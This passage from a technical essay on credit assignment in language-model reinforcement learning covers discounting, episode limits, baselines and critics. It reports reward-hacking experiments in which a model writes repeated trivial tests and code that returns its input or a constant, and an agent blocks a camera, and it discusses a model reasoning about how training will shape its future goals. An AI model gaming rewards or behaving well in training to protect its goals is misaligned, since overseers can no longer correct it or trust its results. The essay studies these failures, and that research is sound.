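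If a rat presses less after the food is devalued, it must be combining its knowledge that the lever produces this food with its new dislike of the food, whereas a rat that presses as often as before is acting from habit. Adams found that rats pressed less if they had earned about 100 rewards before the devaluation, but not if they had earned about 500. More training on the same outcome had made their behavior depend less on it. Neural networks may not follow the same pattern, but the result shows that a long history of reward is poor evidence that an action still depends on its outcome.

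Researchers can run the same kind of test on a trained policy by freezing its weights, changing the value of an outcome and withholding all further reward. The robot with the table would fail because the table has no place to record that the exit is now worthless. With a language model, researchers can describe the change in the prompt. Suppose a model has learned a text game in which the left passage leads, ten moves later, to a silver cup, and the right passage leads to a copper bowl. Only the cup earned reward in training. If researchers then state in the prompt that the cup is worthless and the bowl is valuable, a model acting from habit will still go left.

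If the model goes right, the experimenter has to rule out that any surprising announcement would have had the same effect. An equally long message about an object in neither passage should leave the first move unchanged. The announcement must also be unlike anything in training, or the model may have learned a separate response to it.

A model could still pass by storing a single association between the left passage and the cup, without representing any of the moves between them. Changing the route tests for this. The prompt might say that a bridge has collapsed, so the left passage now leads to the bowl and the right one to the cup, while the cup keeps its value. A model that had stored only the old association would go left, and one that could work out the new route would go right. Animal researchers reason similarly when they treat quick adjustment, after a single reward or a sign, as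 evidence of model-based learning.

The model also has to make its first move without writing notes, so that it can't do its planning on the page.

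## How discounting and episode length limit the argument

A model can learn to choose an early token for its effect on the final score only if training connects the two. Trainers can weaken that connection by discounting reward for each step of delay. They can also cut it by ending the episode before the score arrives, because reward after that point doesn't count.

### What a discount does to an early token

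Discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. A reward loses half its weight every 69 tokens at γ = 0.99 and every 693 tokens at γ = 0.999. The table shows how much of a reward is left after different delays. The longest delay is about the average length of DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME problems.

| Delay in tokens | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
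| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 23,000 | practically 0 | 0.00000001% | 10% |

Suppose all answers in the earlier two-token example have the same length, and the reward arrives 500 tokens after the choice between A and B. With γ = 0.99, B's advantage shrinks from +0.40 to about +0.0026, and the policy-gradient pull on its score shrinks from +0.08 to about +0.0005. Both stay positive because discounting multiplies the values of A and B by the same number, so training still favors B for what it leads to.

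Random variation in the later tokens' terms can hide such a small signal from an early token, because all the tokens train the same weights. The last token gets the full reward, about 150 times as much as the token 500 places earlier. A higher learning rate doesn't fix this, because it enlarges both tokens' terms equally.

This imbalance comes from a common shortcut. If we discount from the start of an episode of T tokens, the quantity to maximize is J = E[γᵀR], and its gradient is

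∇J = E[ γᵀR Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ].

If the delay is measured from the start of the answer, every token has the same multiplier, γᵀR, where γ is the discount factor, T is the answer's length and R is the reward. When all answers have the same length, this is the undiscounted gradient times a constant, so a higher learning rate cancels the discount. Trainers usually measure the delay from each token instead, which gives token t a multiplier of γᵀ⁻ᵗR and so gives later tokens more weight.

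When answers differ in length, discounting can reverse which one training favors. Suppose one opening leads to a careful derivation that takes 500 tokens and succeeds 70 percent of the time, and another leads to a quick guess that takes 50 tokens and succeeds 50 percent of the time. Without a discount, the careful opening is better. With γ = 0.999, the careful opening is worth 0.7 × 0.606 ≈ 0.42 and the quick one is worth 0.5 × 0.951 ≈ 0.48. If the model currently uses each opening half the time, the pull on the careful opening's score changes from +0.05 to about −0.013. The preference reverses when γ falls below about 0.99925, where 0.7γ⁴⁵⁰ = 0.5.

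The effect of discounting also depends on how failures are scored. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, and the model has only a 20 percent chance of solving a problem however long it writes. Its average score is −0.6 before discounting. With γ = 0.999, that becomes −0.57 after 50 tokens but only −0.36 after 500, so training favors delaying the answer. On problems that the model usually solves, the same discount would favor answering sooner.

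Early tokens can still be instrumental steps despite discounting and limited episode length. With a discount, they are a means to reaching a correct answer soon, rather than just reaching one.

### Tokens, turns and whole answers

The best-documented methods for training language models don't discount rewards. Training on human preferences usually sets γ to 1, and GRPO has the same effect because it gives every token in an answer equal credit. Some developers keep the details of their training private. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, trained Google's models with policy gradients but withheld proprietary parts of the procedure.

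The effect of γ also depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the model receives a reward or a response that it could react to, so a step might be one turn of a dialogue or one request to a website. Mathur and colleagues count each reply as a step, and their dialogues average 20 steps. With γ = 0.99 per reply, the first of 20 replies is credited with 83 percent of a reward that follows the last one. If each reply had 200 tokens and the trainer applied the same γ per token instead, the first reply would be credited with almost none of it.

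If a whole answer counts as one step, discounting applies only between answers, so γ has no effect within an answer. Even with γ = 0, the heaviest possible discount, the "x" in "let x be the number of tickets" gets full credit for the result 290 tokens later. porby's argument about tokens therefore still holds in this case.

Episodes are also harder to define when agents work for hours. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, splits long records of an agent's attempts into compacted segments for training. If a trainer gives every segment the final reward, the earliest steps still get credit for the final outcome. If each segment gets only the reward earned within it, each segment is effectively its own episode.

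### Cutting credit off after one step

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want, by taking several steps that work only in combination. MONA combines γ = 0 with an overseer's approval. Their experiments are useful here because they change how far back credit for a reward extends while keeping the rewards the same.

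In the test-writing task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gets a short Python problem described in words. It writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model judges whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem well. The reward for the code is the fraction of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, with a separate set of good tests for each problem. Gemini already solved such problems well, so they told it that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

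Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the tokens in the tests also get credit for the score of the code that follows. MONA treats the tests and the code as two separate one-step episodes, so the tests get credit only for their own score.

For the first 300 to 400 updates, both the ordinary version and the MONA version learned to make fewer mistakes, though the ordinary version was already writing narrower tests. After about 500 updates, the ordinary version was cheating heavily. On a problem that asked for a sorted list, the MONA version sorted the list, but the ordinary version wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The judge did not penalize repeating a correct test, and returning "A" instead of "sorted(A)" saved eight characters, which was worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary version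 settled on ten copies of one test and code that returned a constant.

Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training, but its code did better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA's lower reward follows more or less by definition, because only ordinary training maximizes the total. Both versions tried multi-step cheating during training, but only the version whose tests got credit for the later score learned to rely on it.

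Each MONA step in this task can be up to 4,096 tokens long, and training still credits its first token with the score for the whole step, so the model could still learn to cheat within a step. For example, it could write code that checks for each expected input and returns the matching output without solving the problem.

The gridworld task, Camera Dropbox, has more steps. An agent on a 4×4 grid can push two boxes toward a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in, loses 0.01 for each move, and has at most 50 moves. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is supposed to push in one box and stop. But it can block the camera with a box and then push in both. Blocking the camera earns no points at the time and increases the total reward only through later moves.

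Farquhar and colleagues modeled the overseer's approval by computing a policy that solves the task as intended, then rewarding each action according to how well that policy would do from the resulting position. An agent that optimized one step ahead pushed in a single box, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, cheating appeared only at longer horizons. This is good evidence that a set-up move becomes worthwhile in training once credit reaches far enough to include the reward it leads to.

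Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had worked only because the agent never came across the trick. They started training from a policy that always cheated, and MONA trained the cheating away in about as many steps as it needed to learn the intended behavior from scratch.

### Horizons, discounts and lost performance

A fixed horizon excludes every reward beyond it, however large, whereas discounting only shrinks later rewards. Suppose one reward arrives in 5 steps and another in 50. With γ = 0.9, the first keeps 59 percent of its value and the second keeps 0.5 percent, so the second is still worth more if it starts out 200 times as large. If credit stops after 10 steps, the first keeps its full value and the second is excluded.

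A horizon longer than one step doesn't completely isolate an action from rewards beyond the horizon, though. With a horizon of two, training credits an action with both its own reward and the reward for the next action. Rewards beyond the first action's horizon shape the next action, which affects the reward credited to the first. Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting dynamics are hard to predict but probably milder than those of full-length optimization.

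Looking further ahead doesn't always raise total reward either. They give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the other, would produce this result. The first path has the higher total after one step, the lower total after two, and the higher total after all three.

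In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a longer span of credit made no lasting difference. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could profit most from half of them. Credit across the whole series should have encouraged the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. They tried ways of coordinating, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one, and their rewards rose when they did. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect that the long episodes and simultaneous updates to two agents made learning too difficult. Training may therefore fail to produce a long-range strategy even when credit across the episode favors it.

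Cutting credit short can also reduce performance, by an amount that depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects the value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it reflects the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But MONA gives up strategies that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. Ngo pointed out this drawback using the example of AlphaGo, whose Move 37 against Lee Sedol at first seemed a blunder to top players. Because of this drawback, and because today's systems pose limited risks, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current models.

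### Approval that depends on outcomes

One way to automate approval is to have a frozen model finish the episode after each action and use the final reward as the approval for that action. The approval then depends on the action's later effects, because the action changes the situation that the frozen model takes over. This is true even though the agent in training gets no credit for its own later actions, which makes the training look short-sighted. In the gridworld, if the frozen model pushes in both boxes whenever it finds the camera blocked, blocking the camera earns high approval. Farquhar and colleagues found that this kind of approval brought back multi-step reward hacking in a task about loan applications.

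Setting γ to 0 therefore limits the span of credit only if no later outcome enters the immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to determine approval. In the safest, an overseer predicts how they would complete the task themselves and approves only of actions that would help. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be given what the agent will do next, or asks a stronger predictor, such as a betting market. Basing approval on a simulation of the rest of the episode is riskier. If the agent plays out the rest of the episode in the real environment and the final reward becomes the approval, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

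*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test this range with approval learned from examples. One model predicts the probability that an action is part of intended behavior, another predicts the probability that it is part of cheating, and the approval is the difference between the two probabilities. The table compares Heath's best result with figures Heath took from data released for the original experiments.

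| Training | Steps of training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | about 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath attributes the 11.9 percent to too little training, not to cheating. That seems right, but it also makes the 0 percent in the same row weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails to push even one box into the hole has had little chance to learn a harder strategy. It is still unknown whether learned approval keeps MONA's protection over a full training run.

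### Crediting each reply with a few later rewards

Mathur and colleagues shortened the span of credit for a different reason, to make updates less noisy. During training, they credited each reply with K rewards, which they called "K-step lookahead". The model doesn't simulate the next K replies before it writes.

The method needs a reward for every reply, even when the only natural score is for the whole dialogue. Mathur and colleagues suggest having a judge, such as another language model, score the dialogue after each reply. The reward for a reply is the amount by which it raises the highest score so far. The table shows the calculation for an invented dialogue of four replies.

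| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score so far | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Highest score so far | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reward for this reply | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Credit with K = 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Credit with all later rewards | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The rewards add up to 0.9, the highest score the dialogue reached. Reply 3 gets no credit with K = 1, but with K = 2 it gets credit for the improvement in reply 4, which it may have helped produce. Reply 1 gets no credit for reply 4 unless K is at least 4.

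Mathur and colleagues prove that an estimate based on fewer rewards converges to its average faster as the number of sampled dialogues grows. But using fewer rewards also changes that average, because the method ignores any effect a reply has more than K − 1 replies later. A small K is therefore a good choice when data are scarce or distant effects are weak.

Mathur and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models play characters such as students and therapy patients in dialogues of up to 60 steps. Untrained models tended to drift out of character. The researchers report that training with K-step credit kept the characters consistent through long conversations. The models didn't need long-range credit to learn this. If a judge reads the whole dialogue so far, a reply that contradicts something said 30 replies earlier can lose reward immediately, so the model can learn to stay consistent with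 earlier replies without getting credit for effects on much later ones.

These experiments used recorded dialogues rather than ones the model generated during training. The credit for a reply therefore reflects what followed it in the recording, even if the model would now continue differently.

### Past the edge of the episode

However long an episode is, credit normally stops at its end. Suppose a customer-service model is trained with each conversation as a separate episode. It could end a conversation by encouraging the customer to come back with easier questions, which would raise its reward in later conversations. But the update weights the tokens of the first conversation by that conversation's reward, R₁, and the tokens of the second by R₂. R₂ doesn't weight any token from the first conversation, so training doesn't directly encourage the model to prepare for the second.

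Carlsmith uses the term *incentivized episode* for the period over which training does apply such pressure. If a trainer added up the reward from a customer's first five conversations before updating the model, the incentivized episode would span all five conversations.

The essay *Non-myopia stories* points out that likelihood training has a similar boundary between documents. If a model's performance determined which documents it saw next, it could improve its overall score by doing badly at first and getting easier documents later. But ordinary updates on the early documents wouldn't reward this strategy.

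Selection outside the ordinary updates can restore pressure across episodes, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, so that a learner plays each round against its own previous action. These are the rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
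| Cooperated last round | +0.5 | 0 |

Whatever happened last round, defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and reduces the next round's reward by 1. A learner that counts the next round's reward should therefore cooperate if γ is above 0.5, and one with γ = 0 should always defect. Always cooperating gives a reward of 0 per round, while always defecting gives −0.5.

Krueger and colleagues trained policies with REINFORCE at γ = 0, and the policies almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly changes the learners' settings, such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each learner's updates still used γ = 0. Larger populations and more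 frequent replacement strengthened the effect.

The outer loop compares results that the inner updates ignore because γ = 0. A learner that has been cooperating for a while benefits from its own past cooperation, so it ranks above one that has been defecting. Krueger and colleagues also replaced the population with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over one or more rounds. This too produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one round.

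Each policy in this experiment is a single number, the probability of defecting. Like the robot's table, it can't predict the effects of its actions, although the outer loop selects those actions for their later effects.

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three out of five runs. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But a learner that mostly repeats its last action cooperates mainly after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects mainly after defecting, which earns −0.5. The estimates can then stay close together, and the learner doesn't settle on defecting. REINFORCE passed the same test, so the failure depends on how a method estimates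 value as well as on γ.

Outer loops can affect prediction as well as action. In another test, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the first number made the second exactly zero in the next round, which made it easier to predict. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error on the first number, so learners avoid it under ordinary training. Under population-based training, they often made it anyway, increasing their error in the current round but reducing it in the next.

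Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. Learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests, but it didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training produced more accurate recommenders but also changed users' interests faster and further.

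Developers of large models also choose between training runs and tune their settings, which *Non-myopia stories* treats as a weak outer loop. The essay leaves open whether this selection is strong enough to matter. For it to matter, one episode would also have to affect the reward in another. If every algebra problem starts from a blank page and the order of problems is fixed, solving one can make the next easier only by changing the model's weights.

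### A model that reasons about its own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes an observation involving that exception, from transcripts of standard behavioral evaluations at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models, even though the evaluations didn't mention training or future models. In some cases, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

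Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. They worry that a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change those goals, and pursue them afterward. In the examples they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

This reasoning is about effects beyond the episode, which credit within an episode doesn't directly reward. Højmark and Newman guess that it grew out of reasoning that reinforcement learning does reward, such as working out how a task will be scored. A model that has learned to think about its grader could go on to think about how the grade will change its weights.

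Training may also favor longer-term goals indirectly. *Non-myopia stories* illustrates an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with a system that earns reward for every stamp it collects in a day but wants only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up other stamps and earns less. If it also cares about blue stamps in the future, it has a reason to collect every color now, so that training doesn't change what it wants. The longer-term goal earns more reward within the day, so training could favor it without counting a later day's reward. The essay suggests that training might extend the goal in time more easily than it could correct the goal itself. Nobody has shown that this happened in GLM-5.3.

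The behavior could also come from outside reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a character, the character may pursue aims that the model's reinforcement learning never encouraged. A model with a conscientious character might care about its successors for the same reason a conscientious person would.

The transcripts came from evaluations, so they don't show whether such reasoning changed any update during training. They also don't show how often such knowledge affects what a model does. The forum essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes a model's ability to explain an action's consequences from the influence those consequences have when the model acts. In the cases Højmark and Newman describe, the consequences appear in the model's written reasoning and seem to affect its choice. Researchers could test that influence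 by telling the model that nobody will train on the transcript and checking whether its choice changes.

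## What baselines and value estimates change

Discounts and episode boundaries limit which rewards count toward an early token. Trainers also change the number that multiplies the token's term in the gradient, either by subtracting a baseline from the reward or by replacing part of the reward with a critic's forecast. Either method can make feedback on a token look more local than a score at the end of the episode.

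### Subtracting a baseline

Let b(s) be any number that depends on the text so far, s, but not on the token the model is about to choose. Subtracting b(s) from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason that earlier rewards drop out of it. At a given s, the change is

−Σ π(a | s) b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = −b(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) = −b(s) ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over every possible next token a. The change is zero for each s, so it is also zero on average over all the texts the model writes.

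The baseline can use information that the model doesn't have. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) allows any information that is independent of the current token once s is known, such as a reference answer or the results of other attempts at the same problem. The attempt's own result doesn't qualify. If a trainer used it as the baseline, every multiplier would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

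In the two-token example, the natural baseline is the average success rate, 0.30. The table shows how far one attempt moves B's score, with a learning rate of 1.

| | A, fails | A, succeeds | B, fails | B, succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| No baseline | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Baseline of 0.30 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.24 | +0.56 |

Weighting each entry by its probability gives an average of +0.08 in both rows. The baseline lowers the variance from about 0.090 to 0.046, so a trainer needs about half as many attempts to estimate that average equally well. It also makes every attempt change the score, including the 70 percent that fail and would otherwise change nothing. A failure that began with A now counts slightly in B's favor.

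A baseline alone therefore can't remove an early token's dependence on the outcome. Training still favors B because answers that begin with B succeed more often.

### Same average, different training

Two baselines can give updates with the same average and variance but still train a model differently. In the two-token example, the variance is lowest with a baseline of 0.6 and rises equally on either side, so baselines of 0 and 1.2 both give a variance of 0.090. With a baseline of 0, each success strengthens the token the model chose, and failures change nothing. With a baseline of 1.2, every attempt weakens the chosen token, a little after a success and a lot after a failure.

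Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call the effect of a low baseline "committal". The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, and each repetition makes that action more likely again. They tested this on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, using the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update to an action's score by the action's probability. The policy started out mostly choosing the worst action.

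All fifteen runs reached the best action with a baseline half a point above the minimum-variance baseline. Some runs settled on the action worth 0.7 with a baseline half a point below the minimum, though this gives the same variance as half a point above, and some also did with the minimum-variance baseline.

Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a four-room gridworld. The two rooms next to the starting room held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. Policies trained with low baselines became predictable sooner and tended to earn less reward. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck without reaching any goal. A run can therefore fail to learn the steps toward a distant reward even when the average gradient gives those steps the right credit.

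*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains why the average reward works well as a baseline. Once a policy chooses an action 99 percent of the time, the average reward is almost the same as that action's reward. Subtracting it leaves a value close to zero, so repeating the action barely strengthens it. Without a baseline, each repetition of an action with positive reward raises its score, and the policy may never try the alternatives again. The paper proves that the natural policy gradient with this baseline finds the best action with probability 1, even though the variance of the gradient estimates has no upper limit with or without the baseline.

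These proofs apply less directly to the ordinary policy gradient, which makes much smaller changes to rare actions. Chung and colleagues proved that it eventually reaches the better of two actions, but they found that a bad baseline could keep it near the worse one for a long time.

### One number for every token

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for replacing the critic with a group average. A critic is typically about as large as the model it helps to train, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Training a critic to be accurate at every token is also hard when only the last token gets a score.

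Suppose 3 out of 8 attempts at a problem succeed. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 and every token in a failed one (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. An arithmetic slip that the model later corrected therefore gets +1.29 if the final answer was right, while a correct opening equation gets −0.77 if the attempt failed.

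The group average includes the attempt's own reward, which a baseline isn't supposed to do. Venkatraman and colleagues show that this is harmless. With eight attempts, subtracting the group average gives 7/8 of what subtracting the average of the other seven would give, so the update is only slightly smaller.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Lambert points out that it gives more weight to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. With eight attempts, a success gets +1 when four succeed and about +2.65 when it is the only success, but in both cases the credit still depends on the final answer.

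Undeserved credit averages out over many attempts. If the model can begin with "Let" or "Suppose", and 3 in 8 attempts succeed either way, the average multiplier for each word is 0.375 × 1.29 − 0.625 × 0.77, which is zero apart from rounding. Attempts that use a helpful word succeed more often than that, so the word's average multiplier is positive.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that some of this averaging happens within a single update. Suppose four of the eight attempts share an opening and two of those four succeed. The multipliers on the opening add up to 2 × 1.29 − 2 × 0.77 ≈ 1.03, or 0.26 per attempt. The trainer would get the same result by scoring the opening at 0.5, the success rate of the attempts that used it. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with six attempts per group, 99.8 percent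 of the groups contained a shared opening. But that figure counts openings as short as one token, and every token after the attempts diverge still gets uniform credit.

Because an opening's credit depends on how the model currently continues from it, GRPO can also train a model to abandon a good opening too soon. Sullivan and Koller had a small model choose left or right four times. One path was worth 1, the seven others with the same first move were worth −1, and the remaining eight were worth 0.7. Models trained with GRPO found the best path early, but none took it in the last 50 updates. The average gradient correctly favored the other first move, which is worth 0.7 when later moves are random, while the best path's first move is worth −0.75. When Sullivan and Koller changed GRPO to count each shared sequence of moves only once per group, models took the best path about 75 percent of the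 time.

Real training runs stop before all the undeserved credit has averaged out. GRPO's multipliers have a standard deviation of 1, so the average over n independent attempts is typically off by about 1/√n. If a word raises the success rate by two percentage points, its true average multiplier is about 0.04, and the typical error is at least that large until the word has appeared in nearly 600 attempts.

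A word that happens to appear in a run of rewarded attempts becomes more common in later attempts, so chance can leave a lasting habit. Some of a trained model's habits may therefore never have helped it get a right answer, even though rewards for right answers strengthened them.

The problem gets worse in long tasks. In a survey, Zhang estimates that when 100 turns share one success-or-failure score, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times noisier than in a single-turn problem. Zhang also describes models that became repetitive under this kind of training because the updates were too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones.

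### Credit before the ending

A critic can give different tokens in the same answer different credit. The simplest way to train one is to have it predict the final reward of many unfinished answers. In the two-token example, an accurate critic predicts 0.30 before the first token, 0.20 after A and 0.70 after B. The change in its prediction, −0.10 for A or +0.40 for B, equals that token's advantage and can serve as an immediate signal. The average pull on B's score is still 0.08, but the variance falls to about 0.014 because randomness in the later tokens no longer affects the first token's credit.

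This signal is available as soon as the model has written one token, before anyone knows whether the answer will succeed, but immediate feedback can still reflect a distant outcome. If the checker began to accept only D after B, and the trainer refitted the critic, the signal for B would fall from +0.40 to +0.08 although the first token hadn't changed. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that a perfect critic turns an action's delayed effect on reward into an immediate one.

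Using a later prediction in place of the final reward is called *bootstrapping*. The one-step signal is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at step t and V is the critic's prediction, which is zero once the episode has ended. *Generalized advantage estimation* adds the later signals, with weights that shrink at a rate set by a number λ between 0 and 1:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

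With λ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic's next prediction. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline. The table shows the credit for B at three values of λ when, as before, C succeeds and D fails. In the last column, the critic wrongly predicts 0.10 after B instead of 0.70.

| λ | B then C | B then D | Average | Average with the wrong critic |
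|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.55 | +0.05 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| 1 | +0.70 | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

With an accurate critic, λ changes only the noise. With the wrong critic and λ = 0, B's credit of −0.20 is lower than A's −0.10, so training makes B *less* likely even though B leads to more successes. When λ = 0, a token's credit depends on the critic's prediction of what follows, so the credit is only as accurate as that prediction.

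Both λ and the discount factor γ shrink the weight of later terms, but γ below 1 reduces the credit for distant rewards no matter how accurate the critic is. Schulman and colleagues point out that λ below 1 distorts the average only when the critic is inaccurate. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, λ = 0 gave poor results, and a two-legged robot learned best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99.

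### Wrong critics in long answers

Values of λ that work for robots can fail for language models, whose answers may run to thousands of tokens. With λ = 0.95, less than a millionth of the final reward directly reaches a token 290 places before the end. The rest of the token's credit has to come through the critic's predictions.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that standard PPO training made a reasoning model's answers shorter and less accurate, even though their checker's scores did not depend on length. They traced the problem partly to the critic, which began as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As an answer grew, the critic's predictions rose because the answer was closer to complete. This gave early tokens too much credit, which the researchers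 blame for the shorter answers.

Yuan and colleagues fixed this by first training the critic on answers from a fixed model until its predictions were good. They also used λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the final reward counted in full even for early tokens, while allowing a lower λ for the policy. The model's score on AIME problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

Other work suggests that poor critics are common. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that PPO's critics barely beat chance when ranking candidate steps in mathematics problems. It instead tests what an intermediate point leads to by having the model finish the answer from there several times and averaging the rewards.

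Venkatraman and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on several reasoning tasks and found that an ordinary critic did worse than a group average on Sudoku. To evaluate a move, the critic had to determine whether the partly filled grid could still lead to a solution. Giving the critic the solved grid made it do better than the group average. In another task, a λ of 0.999888 worked better than 1. At that value, the first token of an 8,192-token answer still gets about 40 percent of the final reward directly, so even a slight reliance on the critic made a difference.

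### Whose forecast the token serves

When training uses a critic, the system can contain forward-looking computation that the policy lacks. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a critic that writes out its reasoning before predicting an answer's value, and they find that it predicts better than a critic that gives a number immediately. The policy receives only the resulting number, as a multiplier. The policy could learn to choose B from that number without learning to predict anything, and the developers can discard the critic after training.

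The separation is weaker when the critic and the policy share a network. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools, the critic is a small component attached to the language model. At the end of each segment of an attempt, it predicts the attempt's final reward, and training to reduce its errors also adjusts the language model's weights. This directly encourages the model's activations to carry information about the outcome, but the model may not use that information to choose its next token.

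A critic fitted to rewards also differs from an overseer who approves or disapproves of a step in advance, as in MONA, although both give immediate feedback about the future. Suppose B often succeeds because it sets up a trick that fools the checker. The critic learns from the rewards that followed B, so it predicts 0.70 and gives B a signal of +0.40, just as it would for an honest method. An overseer who sees no honest use for B can give it a low rating, and the trick's later success doesn't raise that rating. Later success also doesn't raise the rating of a good method that the overseer doesn't understand, so MONA can miss it, whereas a critic would learn its value from the results.

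## What changes when rewards are rare

A critic can spread a final score over earlier tokens, but there is little reward to spread if the model almost never succeeds. Researchers call such a reward "sparse", but they also use the word for two other situations, which affect an early step differently.

*Late reward* means the only score comes at the end of an episode, *rare success* means the model seldom earns the reward, and *loose reward* means many different routes earn it. The algebra problem has a late and loose reward because the checker reads only the last line and accepts any working that leads to it. Success is rare only if the model is bad at algebra. A model that guesses a four-digit code in a single action has rare success, at one in 10,000 tries, but its reward is neither late nor loose, because it gets its score at once and only one guess is right.

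porby's argument that early steps become means relies on late reward. Rare success limits how much training can learn from each attempt. A loose reward gives training no grounds for choosing between routes that succeed equally often.

### What a pass-or-fail score can carry

Information theory measures what a score reveals in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

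H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The length of the episode doesn't appear in the formula. The last column of the table gives the chance that eight attempts at the same problem all get the same score.

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt | Eight identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
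| 30% | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 6% |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 92% |

A success at 1 percent is very informative, but 99 attempts in 100 reveal almost nothing.

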